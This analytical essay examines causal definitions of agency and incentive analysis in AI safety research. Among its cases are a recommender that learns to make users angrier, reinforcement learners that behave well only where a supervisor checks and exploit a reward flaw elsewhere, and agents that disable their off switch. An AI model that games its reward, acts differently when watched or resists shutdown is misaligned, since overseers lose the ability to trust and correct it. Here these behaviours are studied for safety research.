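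Extending Algorithm 2 might not be enough. Suppose the restaurant cares about its reputation, and the council starts paying restaurants for empty tables. The restaurant would then cook badly to keep customers away. But if we fixed the customers' behaviour, as Algorithm 1 requires, and the restaurant knew this, its cooking would again make no difference to its income. Algorithm 1 would then find no arrow into the restaurant's cooking rule for Algorithm 2 to interpret.

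A restaurant with first-mover rationality would behave differently, because it would assume that customers would respond even when we had prevented them from doing so. It would change its cooking when the council changed the payments, but not if customers' enjoyment no longer depended on the food. Its cooking would therefore pass both tests and count as a decision, even though the restaurant had misunderstood the experiment. The procedure would miss a restaurant that understood it.

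## Safety analyses that drew the agent wrongly

For several years before *Discovering Agents*, safety researchers drew influence diagrams of AI systems to predict what those systems would try to influence. Kenton and colleagues used their definition to re-examine three of these analyses. In the first two, researchers had concluded that a system had no incentive to influence something it may well have been trying to influence. In the third, they had drawn the agent's policy in a way that left unclear what the agent could observe.

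### Instrumental control incentives

The first two analyses rely on a concept from Everitt and colleagues. An agent has an instrumental control incentive over a variable X if influencing X is a means to its utility. To make this precise, let U be the agent's total utility, and let U_{X_d} be the utility it would get if everything happened as it does under its actual policy, except that X took the value it would have had under action d. The incentive exists in a given situation if, for every optimal policy, there is an action d with

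E[U_{X_d} | observations] ≠ E[U | observations]

The mouse's best policy is to go right, which gets it the cheese with probability 0.70. If it chose right but ended up where going left would have taken it, that probability would fall to 0.30. Because of this difference, the mouse has an instrumental control incentive over its position. It also leaves footprints on the ice whenever it moves, but changing the footprints wouldn't affect its chance of getting the cheese. They are a side effect, which the definition excludes even when every optimal policy produces it.

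Earlier versions of the concept were broader. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* defined an "intervention incentive", which an agent has over X if it could do better by choosing X as well as its own action. By this standard, the mouse has an incentive over the location of the cheese, because putting the cheese on the right every night would raise its success rate from 0.70 to 0.75, even though the mouse can't move the cheese. The older concept also counted variables that would only give the agent better information, such as the firmware in a fitness tracker. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) argued that this overstated the incentives that shape a policy, and focused instead on what an agent has reason to control with its decision.

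The 2021 definition comes with a simple graphical test. A diagram with one decision admits an instrumental control incentive over X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility:

D → … → X → … → U

If no path runs from D to X, the agent can't affect X. If no path runs from X to U, changing X doesn't affect the utility. Either way, the two averages are equal. Conversely, if a path runs from D through X to U, we can choose equations that pass the effect of the agent's action along it, so that the utility depends on X.

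"Admits" means only that some model with this diagram has the incentive. If p = 0.5, the mouse's choice has no effect on where it tends to end up, so the mouse has no incentive over its position, although the path D → X → U remains. The path test can therefore rule out an incentive but can't confirm one. This suits safety work, where researchers mostly want to show that a system has no reason to manipulate something. It also means that their most dangerous mistake is to leave a real path out of the diagram, because the test could then rule out an incentive that the system has.

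### A recommender rewarded for predicted clicks

A recommender system chooses posts to show a user. Everitt and colleagues were concerned that a system trained to get clicks might change people's opinions to make their clicks easier to predict or more frequent. Their first diagram has five variables:

- H₁, the user's original opinions;
- M, the system's model of those opinions;
- D, the posts it shows;
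- H₂, the user's opinions after seeing the posts;
- U, the number of clicks.

The posts affect the user's opinions, which affect the clicks, so there is a path D → H₂ → U. The system therefore has an instrumental control incentive over the user's opinions. For example, it might show posts that provoke strong emotions because emotional users are easier to predict.

Everitt and colleagues proposed rewarding the system for predicted clicks instead of real ones. In the new diagram, U depends only on the posts and on M, the model of the user's original opinions. The posts still affect H₂, but no arrow leads from H₂ to U, so they concluded that the system no longer had an incentive to manipulate opinions.

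Kenton and colleagues asked where the click predictions come from. A company would usually fit its prediction model to records of past users, and the way those users reacted to posts would affect what the model learned. The mechanism H̃₂, which determines how people's opinions respond to posts, then affects Ũ, which determines how the reward depends on the posts. The system trains on this reward, so its policy depends on Ũ:

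H̃₂ → Ũ → D̃

For example, suppose new users click on 40% of calm posts and 30% of angry ones. After a few weeks of seeing angry posts, they become angrier and click on 60% of them. A prediction model fitted to those users' later records will predict click rates of 60% for angry posts and 40% for calm ones, so the recommender will choose angry posts. It does so only because angry posts make users angrier. If reading posts didn't change users' opinions, they would still click on only 30% of angry posts, and the recommender would choose calm ones.

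Everitt and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They warned that the predictions must describe how the original user would react, without "baking in" the effect of earlier posts. They suggested training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the system offered it individually. In our example, this model would predict 30% for angry posts no matter how people's opinions changed later, and the recommender would choose calm posts.

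The same influence diagram fits a system that exploits changes in people's opinions and one that doesn't. Running Algorithms 1 and 2 wouldn't correct the diagram, because Algorithm 2 discards the arrow H̃₂ → Ũ, which isn't terminal. The correction is to keep the mechanised graph, which shows the arrow. The tilted-floor example had the same problem, since the diagram D → X → U couldn't show that the ice affected where the cheese would be.

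Kenton and colleagues interpret the path from H̃₂ to D̃ as a sign that the recommender is influencing people in a goal-directed way. That fits the recommender that shows angry posts, but I don't think the path alone is enough to show this. A designer might study how posts affect people and penalise the system for showing any that make them angrier. If angry posts stopped making people angrier, she would drop the penalty and the system might start showing them. This also produces the path H̃₂ → Ũ → D̃, but here the system's dependence on how people respond protects users. We can't tell whether such a dependence is harmful without looking at what the reward encourages.

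### Rewarding an agent as if people stayed the same

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, analyse the recommender in a way that avoids the hidden dependence. They call a part of the world, such as a user's preferences, "delicate" if it is hard to specify a good reward for it and deliberate influence on it could easily do harm. They train the agent on the reward it would get if its action had no effect on the delicate part.

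To calculate this reward, designers need to decide what would have happened to the delicate part otherwise. They can simulate a trusted default policy, assume a rule for how the delicate part normally changes, or hold it at its current value. Farquhar and colleagues interpret the recommender's model of the user as the third option. The system's reward is the clicks it would get from the user as she is now, so it gains nothing if she changes.

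One example of the approach involves an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1. The short path would give 10, but a person blocks it, and the agent can push him into the river. An ordinary agent pushes him and gets the 10. An agent trained as if the person always stayed on the path expects no reward from the short path, so it takes the long one. But if it sometimes acts at random and knocks him into the river by accident, it then takes the short path. The agent doesn't push people to clear the way, but it also doesn't try to keep them out of the river.

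Farquhar and colleagues also tested the approach on a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. The simulated users always became more interested in whatever the system showed them. All three ways of calculating the reward slowed the change in users' preferences without making the recommendations meaningfully less accurate, but preferences still changed. Even random recommendations changed them somewhat, and accurate ones changed them more because an accurate system keeps showing people topics they already like.

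An instrumental control incentive is therefore only one way for a system to cause harm. Removing it is enough only if the delicate part is also "stable", meaning that the agent is unlikely to damage that part through influence it has no motive for. Farquhar and colleagues note that stability is hard to prove for any real system, and that earlier proposals had relied on it without saying so.

### When to trust the path test

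Kenton and colleagues conclude that graphical incentive analysis can be trusted only when no mechanisms other than those of decisions have incoming arrows. Theorem 3 has a similar condition, because the influence diagram can't represent arrows from one mechanism to another unless they point to a decision's mechanism. In the recommender fitted to past users, the arrow H̃₂ → Ũ violates this condition.

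The rule is useful because designers can often check it without experiments. They know whether they wrote a reward by hand, fitted it to data or asked people for ratings. If they fitted it to data, they can ask what would have made the data different. This takes much less work than testing every pair of variables.

But the rule is stricter than many purposes require. Even the recommender trained on individually offered posts would probably break it. That recommender predicts clicks using M, an imperfect model of the user's original opinions, so its click model responds to how common those opinions are (H̃₁) and how accurate M is (M̃). This doesn't give the system an incentive to change the user's opinions, because the posts affect neither H₁ nor M. The tilted floor example also breaks the rule, although the path test correctly shows that the mouse uses its position as a means of getting the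 cheese.

To tell whether the recommender has a reason to influence opinions, I think it makes more sense to look for a path from H̃₂ to D̃, which is the path that originally worried Kenton and colleagues. If it exists, we should find out how the dependence arises before relying on the absence of a path in the influence diagram. Kenton and colleagues suggest in *Discovering Agents* that mechanised graphs could help generalise incentive analysis to dependent mechanisms, but they leave this to future work.

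### An actor that looks like part of the environment

In the second case, the influence diagram itself is wrong. Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding it for what it does, and many such systems have two parts. A critic learns to predict how much reward each action will bring, and an actor learns to choose the actions that the critic rates highly.

Kenton and colleagues consider a version with a single step. The critic produces Q, a list with one estimate for each action. The actor chooses A, which affects the state of the world S, which determines the reward R. Y is the critic's estimate for the chosen action, and the critic wants it to be close to the actual reward. Its utility is

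W = −(R − Y)²

In 2019, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano pointed out privately that one apparently reasonable diagram of this system gives the wrong answer. It marks Q as the only decision and W as the only utility, and treats the actor as part of the environment. The arrows are:

- Q → Y → W, because the estimates determine Y;
- A → Y, because the action determines which estimate counts;
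- A → S → R → W, because the action produces the reward.

The only directed path from the decision to the utility is Q → Y → W. The state S and the reward R aren't on it, so by the path test there is no incentive to influence either. But an actor-critic system is built to obtain reward, and it influences the state to get it.

The diagram has no arrow from Q to A because the critic's estimates affect the actor only through training. Changing the estimates within one episode doesn't change what the actor does. If the critic changes its rule for producing estimates and the actor has time to learn, the actor changes its own rule. An arrow between mechanisms, Q̃ → Ã, represents this dependence. If the actor instead read the estimates before each action, there would be an ordinary arrow Q → A, and the path Q → A → S → R → W would reveal the incentive.

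Kenton and colleagues apply Algorithm 1 to identify the agents. If we change how actions affect the state, the critic's best estimates change, so there is an arrow S̃ → Q̃. If we make the same change but hold the critic's rule fixed, the actor's rule stays the same, because its only objective is to choose the action with the highest estimate. So there is no arrow S̃ → Ã, although such a change can still affect the actor's rule by changing the critic's.

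The two terminal edges are W̃ → Q̃, which makes Q a decision with utility W, and Ỹ → Ã, which makes A a decision with utility Y. They aren't connected, so Algorithm 2 gives them different colours and finds two agents. The arrows between object-level variables are the same as in Christiano's diagram, but A is now a square and Y a diamond. The rule about incoming arrows would also have given us reason to doubt his diagram, which marks A as a chance variable even though Ã responds to Q̃.

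Even with the corrected diagram, the path test gives the wrong answer about incentives if we run it separately for each agent. The actor's path to its own utility is A → Y, and the critic's is still Q → Y → W, so neither goes through S or R. The test was designed for a single agent with one decision, and Kenton and colleagues say that a system like this needs a concept that captures the combined influence of the actor and critic.

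They also give a simpler diagram that does work, A → S → R, which leaves out the critic and treats the whole system as one agent whose utility is the reward. The path test then finds an incentive over both the state and the reward. So a less detailed description can be more useful here, provided that the actor and critic together do behave like an agent that pursues reward.

### A critic that prefers easy predictions

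That condition can fail even if both parts pursue their own utilities perfectly. The following example is a new calculation based on the two-agent diagram and doesn't appear in *Discovering Agents*.

The actor has two actions. The safe one always pays 0.5, and the risky one pays 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise nothing, which averages 0.6. An accurate critic rates them at 0.5 and 0.6, so the actor takes the risky action. The critic's estimate is right on average, but the actual reward is always either 1 or 0, so its expected squared error is

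0.6 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.6)² = 0.24

Now let the critic rate the risky action at only 0.4. The actor switches to the safe action, which pays exactly the 0.5 that the critic predicted:

| Critic's rating of the risky action | Actor's choice | Expected squared error | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Risky | 0.24 | 0.6 |
| 0.4 | Safe | 0 | 0.5 |

A critic that took full account of its influence on the actor would understate the value of the risky action, so the actor would avoid it. The critic's predictions would then be perfect, but the system would earn less reward. Someone using the one-agent diagram would wrongly predict that the system takes the risky action.

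Whether we should expect this depends on what "best response" means. In the two-agent diagram, a best response treats the actor's rule as fixed. If the actor will take the risky action anyway, lowering the rating to 0.4 raises the critic's error from 0.24 to 0.28, so the critic should be accurate. If we add the arrow Q → A, the actor reads the ratings before acting, and subgame perfect equilibrium requires the critic to anticipate its reaction. The critic then rates the risky action too low. The restaurant example raised a similar question about whether to count the effect of the restaurant's cooking on future customers.

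Even if neither the actor nor the critic exploits the other, they can get stuck with the safe action. If the actor never takes the risky action, the critic's rating of it doesn't affect the critic's error, so the critic has no incentive to change a rating of 0.4. While the rating stays there, the actor has no incentive to switch. So the game has an equilibrium with the safe action as well as one with the risky action.

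Occasional exploration removes the bad equilibrium if the critic treats the actor's rule as fixed. When the actor tries each action at least one time in ten, this critic does best by rating the risky action at 0.6, and the actor then prefers that action. But a critic that accounts for its influence on the actor would still underrate the risky action. Rating it at 0.49 would reduce the critic's expected squared error from about 0.22 to 0.03, because the actor would take that action only one time in ten.

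Standard critics learn to predict the reward from the actor's action, and their training doesn't reinforce steering the actor towards predictable actions. They behave more like the critic that treats the actor's rule as fixed. To predict what an actor-critic system will do, we therefore need to know how each part learns as well as what it optimises. Assuming that both parts play best responses isn't enough, because the prediction changes with what each part treats as fixed.

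### When a supervisor overrides the agent

In the third case, something other than the agent can change its actions. A supervisor might stop a robot before it reaches a staircase, or damage to its motors might make it turn left when it tries to turn right. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) models this with a modified-action Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process describes how an agent's actions affect a sequence of states and rewards. The modified version adds a rule that determines which action takes place, given the state and the agent's policy.

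The influence diagram shows the agent's whole policy as a single decision node. The override rule is an ordinary node with an arrow into the policy. A reader could take that arrow for an ordinary information edge and conclude that the robot sees what the supervisor will do.

Kenton and colleagues draw each action as a separate decision, D₁, D₂ and so on. Each decision Dᵢ affects the state only through a variable Xᵢ, which records the action that actually takes place. The robot observes the state but not the override. Its decision rules and the rules for overriding it appear only in the mechanised graph, where arrows such as X̃₁ → D̃₁ show that the robot's policy can adapt to being overridden.

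The difference matters for a robot that might misbehave when nobody is watching. If the robot has learned over many trials that the supervisor stops it near the stairs, it may avoid the stairs or look for a way round the supervisor, but it must use the same policy every night. If it can see each night whether the supervisor is on duty, it can behave well when the supervisor is there and badly otherwise. The original diagram doesn't clearly distinguish these two robots.

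This case is less serious than the other two because the problem is a confusing diagram, not a false conclusion. Langlois and Everitt explain in the text that a learning algorithm can respond to the override rule without observing it directly, since the rule affects the experience the algorithm learns from. Their results about how particular algorithms behave don't depend on how we draw the policy.

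### Which learners noticed the overrides

Those results date from 2021 and cover the reinforcement learning algorithms that were standard at the time. Some algorithms learned to get round overrides and others behaved as if there were none. Langlois and Everitt traced the difference to what each algorithm is trying to calculate:

- Evolution strategies try many policies and keep changing them in whichever direction earns more reward. They take overrides fully into account, because overrides affect the reward each policy earns.
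- Q-learning estimates the value of each action on the assumption that the agent will take the best available action afterwards. It ignores overrides, and learns the policy that would be best without them.
- Sarsa estimates the value of each action on the assumption that the agent will keep following its current policy. If it uses the next action the policy chose ("virtual" Sarsa), it ignores overrides. If it uses the next action that actually took place ("empirical" Sarsa), it takes account of future overrides but ignores the possibility that someone will override its current action.

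Leike and colleagues had suggested a different explanation in 2017, after finding that Sarsa adapted to changes in its actions while Q-learning didn't. They thought Sarsa adapted because it is "on-policy", meaning that it evaluates the policy it is following, while Q-learning evaluates a different one. But Virtual Sarsa is also on-policy and ignores overrides, so being on-policy can't be the whole explanation.

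Langlois and Everitt tested the algorithms on a small task with a supervisor. The agent first chooses whether to work in a simulation or in reality, and one time in ten it gets the opposite of what it chose. In the simulation, the agent gets a reward of 0 for completing the task and 1 for exploiting a flaw in the reward. In reality, these rewards are 2 and 3. Before the agent acts in reality, the supervisor checks what the agent's policy would do in the simulation. If it would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent gets a penalty of 3.

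Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 training runs. The average rewards in this table follow from the payoffs:

| Algorithm | First choice | In the simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploit | Exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Complete | Exploit | 2.7 |

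An honest agent that chose reality and completed the task everywhere would average 1.8. The evolution strategy did better by behaving well in the simulation and exploiting the reward's flaw in reality. Q-learning did worst, because the supervisor caught it every time it reached reality. Langlois and Everitt still say that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa were arguably the best agents to have, since their behaviour made the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

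Ignoring overrides isn't always safer. In one of two further tasks, a supervisor could interrupt the agent unless it first disabled its off switch. In the other, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, but drinking it often made its later actions random. Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy disabled the off switch and avoided the whisky. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the switch alone but drank the whisky, because they didn't account for its effect on their later actions.

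A designer can sometimes get both good behaviours by choosing which action the algorithm records. If a Q-learner records the action it intended instead of the one that was executed, it treats the whisky's effects as part of the environment and learns to avoid the whisky. The designer can have it record the intended action for the whisky and the executed action when a supervisor interrupts.

Neither paper discusses a problem that these algorithms also raise for the causal definition. Kenton and colleagues include the arrow X̃₁ → D̃₁ because an agent would generally do worse by ignoring overrides. But a Q-learner that records executed actions does ignore them, so an experimenter who changed the override rule wouldn't find that arrow. The Q-learner violates the best-response assumption, even though it learns the best policy for a world without overrides.

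It also fails the second test for a terminal edge. We can cut the Q-learner's decisions off from their effects by replacing every action with a random one. The Q-learner still watches the random actions and learns which ones bring the most reward. If we change the rewards, its policy changes too, although none of its choices has any effect. Algorithm 1 therefore removes the terminal label, as it did for the hungry mouse that leaned towards the cheese, and Algorithm 2 then finds no agent.

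An evolution strategy would pass this test, apart from random drift, because every policy would earn the same when all its actions were random. So the procedure would classify the evolution strategy, which disables its off switch, as an agent, but not the Q-learner, which leaves the switch alone. A safety researcher would want to detect the Q-learner too, because it still pursues reward whenever its actions have an effect, though missing it might be acceptable if the aim were to detect only systems that resist control.

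### Incentives beyond a single decision

The path test applies directly only to an agent with one decision. Everitt and colleagues note that researchers can sometimes use it for a sequence of decisions by assuming a policy for the later ones. Hammond and colleagues hoped that causal games and mechanised graphs would allow a more general approach. They suggested asking, for a game with several equilibria, whether a particular agent has an incentive over a particular variable in any rational outcome. In the example with the safe and risky actions, the answer could depend on which equilibrium the actor and critic reached.

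Others had begun to study specific cases with several agents. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2023) cites 2022 work by Ward, Toni and Belardinelli on incentives to manipulate human feedback when several agents learn from rewards.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) defines when an agent intends to cause an outcome, and proves that the graphical conditions for intention are the same as those for an instrumental control incentive. Both use the path test, which requires the outcome to lie downstream of the agent's decision and upstream of its utility. The two definitions differ in other ways, but a diagram that leaves out part of such a path would mislead us about both. From Christiano's diagram, for example, we would conclude that the critic couldn't intend to affect the reward.

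Researchers have also continued to use the original test. *MONA* (2025) proposes a training method to keep agents from exploiting flaws in their reward over several steps. Each action earns an immediate reward and an overseer's approval, but no credit for later rewards. The path test shows that an ordinary reinforcement learning agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward, while a MONA agent's incentive covers only the current state, the immediate reward and the approval.

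The approval raises the same question as the predicted clicks. An overseer who approves of actions for their long-term effects needs some idea of how later states come about. If she gets it from watching how earlier episodes ended, the mechanisms of later states affect the mechanism of the approval, and through it the agent's policy. Under Kenton and colleagues' rule, we then couldn't rely on the path test alone. The dependence would be harmless if she used what she learned to reject actions that set up a later exploit. But if she had seen only that those episodes ended with high rewards, she might approve of such actions, and the agent would learn to take them.

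## How the verdict depends on the variables and on the creation process

Kenton and colleagues gave two diagrams of the same actor-critic system, one with two agents and a less detailed one with a single agent. Both are correct because Algorithm 2 labels each variable as a decision, a utility or a chance variable only in relation to the other variables on the experimenter's list. Changing the list can therefore change the labels without any change to the system.

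### Leaving something out

Suppose an experimenter studying the mouse hasn't noticed the cheese, which is usually on the right. She records only the mouse's choice, D, and its position, X. The mouse goes right when it never slips and left when it always slips, so she finds an arrow from the ice to its decision rule. This arrow passes the first test for a terminal edge because X has no children among the variables she recorded, and it passes the second because the mouse stops responding to the ice once a belt decides where it ends up. Algorithm 2 therefore marks X as a utility, and she concludes that the mouse likes being on the right.

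Another experimenter can see where the mouse ends up and whether it gets the cheese, but not what it chose. When he moves the cheese from the right to the left, the mouse goes from spending 75% of its nights on the right to 25%. If he puts cheese on both sides or on neither, this response disappears. From these results, Algorithm 2 marks the mouse's position as a decision.

Kenton and colleagues describe both effects in general terms. If a utility is missing from the list of variables, the procedure labels its parents as utilities instead, and if a decision is missing, it labels the decision's children as decisions. So when the procedure finds that a system values something "for its own sake", this means only that no variable further downstream on the list explains the response. The first experimenter can't tell whether the mouse wants to be on the right or wants something it finds there.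 She might suspect that it wants something there if someone moved the cheese and the mouse changed its policy for no reason she had recorded.

### The thermometer

Kenton and colleagues illustrate the point with a designer who draws a blueprint, B. The blueprint affects what kind of thermometer, T, gets built, and this affects whether its readings are correct, C. Three modellers study the same process with different lists:

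| Variables on the list | Blueprint | Thermometer | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, T and C | Decision | Chance | Utility |
| T and C | Not listed | Decision | Utility |
| B and T | Decision | Utility | Not listed |

The first modeller finds that the designer would draw a different blueprint if the workshop interpreted blueprints by another convention, or if people measured temperature on another scale. Only her response to the scale is terminal, because she cares about the workshop's convention only as a means of getting correct temperature readings. The second modeller finds that a change of scale leads to a different thermometer, so he marks the thermometer as a decision. The third modeller finds that the designer chooses her blueprint to get a particular kind of thermometer.

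The first two modellers seem to disagree. One finds no arrow from the mechanism of correctness to the mechanism of the thermometer, and the other finds one. But the symbol T̃ means different things in their graphs. For the first modeller, it is P(T | B), the way the workshop turns a blueprint into a thermometer. For the second, who has no blueprint on his list, it is the overall distribution of thermometers:

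P(T) = Σ_b P(T | B = b) P(B = b)

This sum includes the designer's choice of blueprint. Suppose people switch from Celsius to Fahrenheit and the designer changes her blueprint to match. P(B) changes, and so P(T) changes too, but P(T | B) stays the same because the workshop still builds whatever the blueprint shows. Both modellers therefore expect Fahrenheit thermometers, and they differ only in where they record the designer's decision.

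The third modeller is in the same position as the experimenter who hadn't noticed the cheese. The designer did want a Celsius thermometer, but this modeller couldn't have predicted that she would stop wanting one when the scale changed.

### Choosing the variables

The experimenter has to choose the variables for Algorithm 1 herself, and Kenton and colleagues give advice on how to do so. Each variable should represent either a way for an agent to influence the world or something valuable in itself. The experimenter needs to know how to measure and set both the variable and its mechanism. A variable's possible values must cover every outcome without overlapping, so if the mouse could stay in the middle, X would need a third value.

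The variables must also be logically independent, meaning that no value of one rules out a value of another. For example, the list can't include both the mouse's position and its distance from the left-hand wall, because leave-one-out discovery would require the experimenter to put the mouse on the right-hand square and right next to the left-hand wall at the same time.

This advice rules out bad lists, but it leaves many reasonable ones that differ in detail. The paper warns that the level of detail may affect whether the procedure finds any agents, although Kenton later said he expected it not to. I think the warning is justified, at least when a coarser description leaves variables out. For example, someone who studies animal tracks might record only the mouse's choices and its footprints. The mouse doesn't care about its footprints, so its decision rule wouldn't respond to anything on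 that list, and the procedure would find no agent.

Leaving variables out can also make an agent appear. Kenton and colleagues don't give an example of this, but a cleverer version of the wind-up toy provides one. This toy can smell cheese and feel the floor. Its maker has built in a rule:

- on a floor with good grip, head towards the smell;
- on a slippery floor, head away from it;
- on a moving belt, or if the smell comes from both sides or neither, go right.

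If we record only D, X and U, this toy behaves exactly like the mouse in all sixteen combinations of ice and cheese, so the procedure labels it an agent. If we also record the smell and the feel of the floor, which the toy observes, we can make changes that its maker didn't plan for, such as scenting the empty square or laying a floor that feels rough but is slippery. A mouse would learn from its failures and change its decision rule, while the toy would keep the same rule and keep failing. The procedure therefore finds no agent when these two variables are included.

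### Thermostats and frozen policies

The clever toy goes the right way in all sixteen combinations because its maker worked out in advance which way it should go. Kenton and colleagues discuss the same issue using a thermostat. If someone alters a heater so that it cools the room, a thermostat already on the wall will still switch the heater on when the room is cold, making the room colder. The thermostat doesn't adapt, so on their account it isn't an agent. But if the designers had known about the altered heater, they would probably have designed the thermostat differently, so the thermostat together with its creation process counts as an agent.

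They treat reinforcement learning in the same way. Suppose we train a robot mouse with the cheese usually on the right, freeze its policy and then put the cheese on the left nine nights out of ten. The robot keeps going right, as the wind-up toy did, but if we trained it again, it would learn to go left. Kenton and colleagues count the training process as the agent, but in general not the policy it produces. (Trained systems that can still adapt within a conversation or a task are a harder case.)

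The same question arises for the thermostat as for the thermometer. We can treat its decision rule as the fixed wiring of the unit on the wall, or as whatever wiring the factory would produce, which depends on the designers. In an experiment, the first corresponds to altering the heater after the thermostat leaves the factory, and the second to altering it before the designers start work. The decision rule adapts only in the second case.

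### Does this locate agency or only move it?

Kenton and colleagues consider it an important insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them, though they admit that having to consider this process may seem inconvenient.

One argument for considering how an object was created comes from the example of a rock that blocks a pipe. Neither the rock nor a purpose-built plug would grow if someone widened the pipe. But the plug's manufacturer would have made a bigger plug for a wider pipe, whereas the rock would have been the same size. If we ignore how the two objects came about, we can't explain why the plug seems to have a purpose and the rock doesn't.

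Including the creation process also helps with prediction. If a company retrains its recommender every week, and angry posts stop making users click, next week's recommender will probably show fewer of them. To predict this, we need to know what the training rewards. The safety analyses of the recommender also depended on this, since they were about what kind of policy training would produce.

On the other hand, a thermostat together with its designers includes several people who would count as agents without the thermostat, so calling the whole combination an agent seems to describe only them. By the same reasoning, a spoon would be part of an agent, because its maker would have shaped it differently if soup were solid. There is also no obvious place to stop tracing the agency back, because the designers' own responses depend on how they were educated and how their ancestors evolved.

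Attributing agency to the training process may also distract us from the system that could do harm. People usually use a trained system after its policy is frozen. A frozen policy can respond to thousands of situations in ways that all lead to the same result. If that result is harmful, calling the training process the real agent doesn't help the victims. The creation process can also mislead us about what the system will do. Training rewarded the robot mouse for getting cheese, but after we move the cheese, the robot heads away from it nine nights out of ten.

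I think the critics are right that the finished thermostat isn't an agent under this definition, and that including its designers doesn't change that. But the definition isn't arbitrary. We can ask whether the wiring would change if we altered the heater today, or whether it would have changed if we had altered the heater before the design stage, and each question has a definite answer. Using the word "agent" for both causes confusion, which people could avoid by stating when the heater is altered.

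The same researchers haven't always used the word "agency" in the same way. In their later post, MacDermott and colleagues interpret it as goal-directedness, or acting "as if trying to direct the world in some particular direction". A finished thermostat with an ordinary heater seems to meet that description, even without considering its designers.

### Reflexes and ants

Carey objected that nothing specifies which part of a physical system is its policy, a problem that comes before any of these questions. He added that we also need to know which of the policy's causes represent the influence of actions on the world.

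An action can't cause itself, so when the mouse's graph has an arrow from the cheese to the decision rule, something that exists before the choice must carry information about the choice's effects. It could be a memory or a prediction, but the graph doesn't show where in the mouse's brain to look for it. Carey asked whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a representation of a desire to save its queen, and how accurate the ant's belief about the coming battle would have to be for that representation to count. He doubted that such questions have objectively right answers.

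Everitt replied that evolution would have given people other spinal reflexes if their ancestors had lived in another kind of world, and that we can therefore treat a reflex as evolution's decision. In his view, the reflex inherits its agency from evolution, as a thermostat does from its designers. He said the same about the ant.

However, a trait that would be different in a different world doesn't necessarily serve a purpose. Human blood might be blue if our ancestors had evolved to carry oxygen with copper, as octopuses do, but blood isn't red in order to achieve anything. The second test for a terminal edge can distinguish the colour of blood from a purposeful reflex, at least in a thought experiment. The reflex that pulls a hand away from a flame would probably not have evolved if pulling away did nothing to prevent burns, whereas blood would probably be the same colour even if its colour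 had no effect on survival.

Everitt's other reply is that repeated play shows which variables are mechanisms. We can apply this to the ant by treating each generation as a round. Whether an ant fights and whether the queen survives are then object-level variables, and the inherited tendency to fight is the policy. Colonies whose ants fought well in the past left more descendants, so the information about what fighting achieves comes from earlier rounds. No ant needs a belief about the battle, so we don't have to ask how accurate that belief must be.

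But if an ant can also learn from its own fights, we could equally treat each fight as a round. The ant's policy would then be whatever it had learned so far, and its inherited tendency would be part of the background. Each choice of rounds clearly separates policy from background, but we can't work out which to choose by examining the ant's body. Carey's objection therefore still applies to the choice of rounds.

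Everitt was interested in a further idea, which he called "proper agents". These are agentic in themselves and don't just inherit their agency from evolution, design or training. We can tell the two kinds of agency apart by when the change happens:

| System | If its actions start having different effects now | If they had always had those effects |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Keeps its wiring | Designers would have wired it differently |
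| Frozen trained policy | Stays the same | Training would have produced another policy |
| Spinal reflex | Stays the same | Evolution would probably have produced another reflex |
| Person | Usually changes what they do | Would also have learned to act differently |

Everitt thought an ant probably wasn't quite a proper agent but that a human was, because people can adapt to a new environment without evolving again. He described these thoughts as half-developed.

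The idea answers the complaint that the definition only moves agency around, because it distinguishes the designer from the thermostat. But we have to specify which changes a proper agent can adapt to. A bandit algorithm adapts by itself when the arms start paying differently, but it won't look for another machine if all the arms stop paying. The clever toy adapts by itself to every change to the ice and the cheese that its maker planned for. Even people can't adapt to changes they can't detect. I think proper agency is therefore a matter of degree, and we would need to choose a range of changes to measure it.

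### Agency relative to a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that every claim about agency depends on choices like these. They start from an account by Barandiaran and others, in which an agent is separate from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to reach that goal. To check whether a system has these four properties, they argue, we have to make four choices, which together form a "reference frame":

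- where to draw the boundary between the system and its surroundings;
- which causal variables to use in deciding where an action comes from;
- what makes a goal meaningful;
- which changes in behaviour count as adapting.

The physicist Niels Bohr gave an example of the first choice. We can count a stick as part of the person using it or as part of the environment, depending on what they are doing with it. Similarly, the boundary of a machine learning system could include its whole neural network and its random number generator, or only the last few layers of the network. Abel and colleagues point out that this choice can change which policy is optimal.

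For the second choice, Abel and colleagues rely on Kenton and colleagues, who had already written that decisions and utilities depend on a frame. Abel and colleagues go further and claim that one plausible set of variables can reveal an agent where another shows none. The clever toy supports this claim, because the procedure finds an agent with the short list of variables but not with the longer one. The thermometer example doesn't quite support it, because all three modellers find an agent and disagree only about the labels.

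Their example for the third choice is a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C. We could say that this is its goal, just as we could say that a rock's goal is to roll downhill. The causal definition can help here, because if we changed how the thermostat's output affects the room, its output would stay the same. We would therefore have no reason to say that it was aiming at 20°C.

The fourth choice is harder to avoid. A policy that chooses different actions in different situations is adaptive if any change in output counts, but we can also call it fixed because it always does the same thing in the same situation. Abel and colleagues quote the engineer Lotfi Zadeh, who wrote in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something, and that the important question is what it is adaptive to. The causal definition counts only changes of policy, so it still depends on how we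 separate a policy from what it responds to.

I think Abel and colleagues overstate their case when they describe the choice of frame as arbitrary. The longer list for the toy lets us make every change that the shorter one does, and more, so it is better for predicting what the toy will do in a new environment. The shorter list is good enough if the toy will only encounter the sixteen combinations. Once we know which changes matter to us, we can find out by experiment how the toy responds to them.

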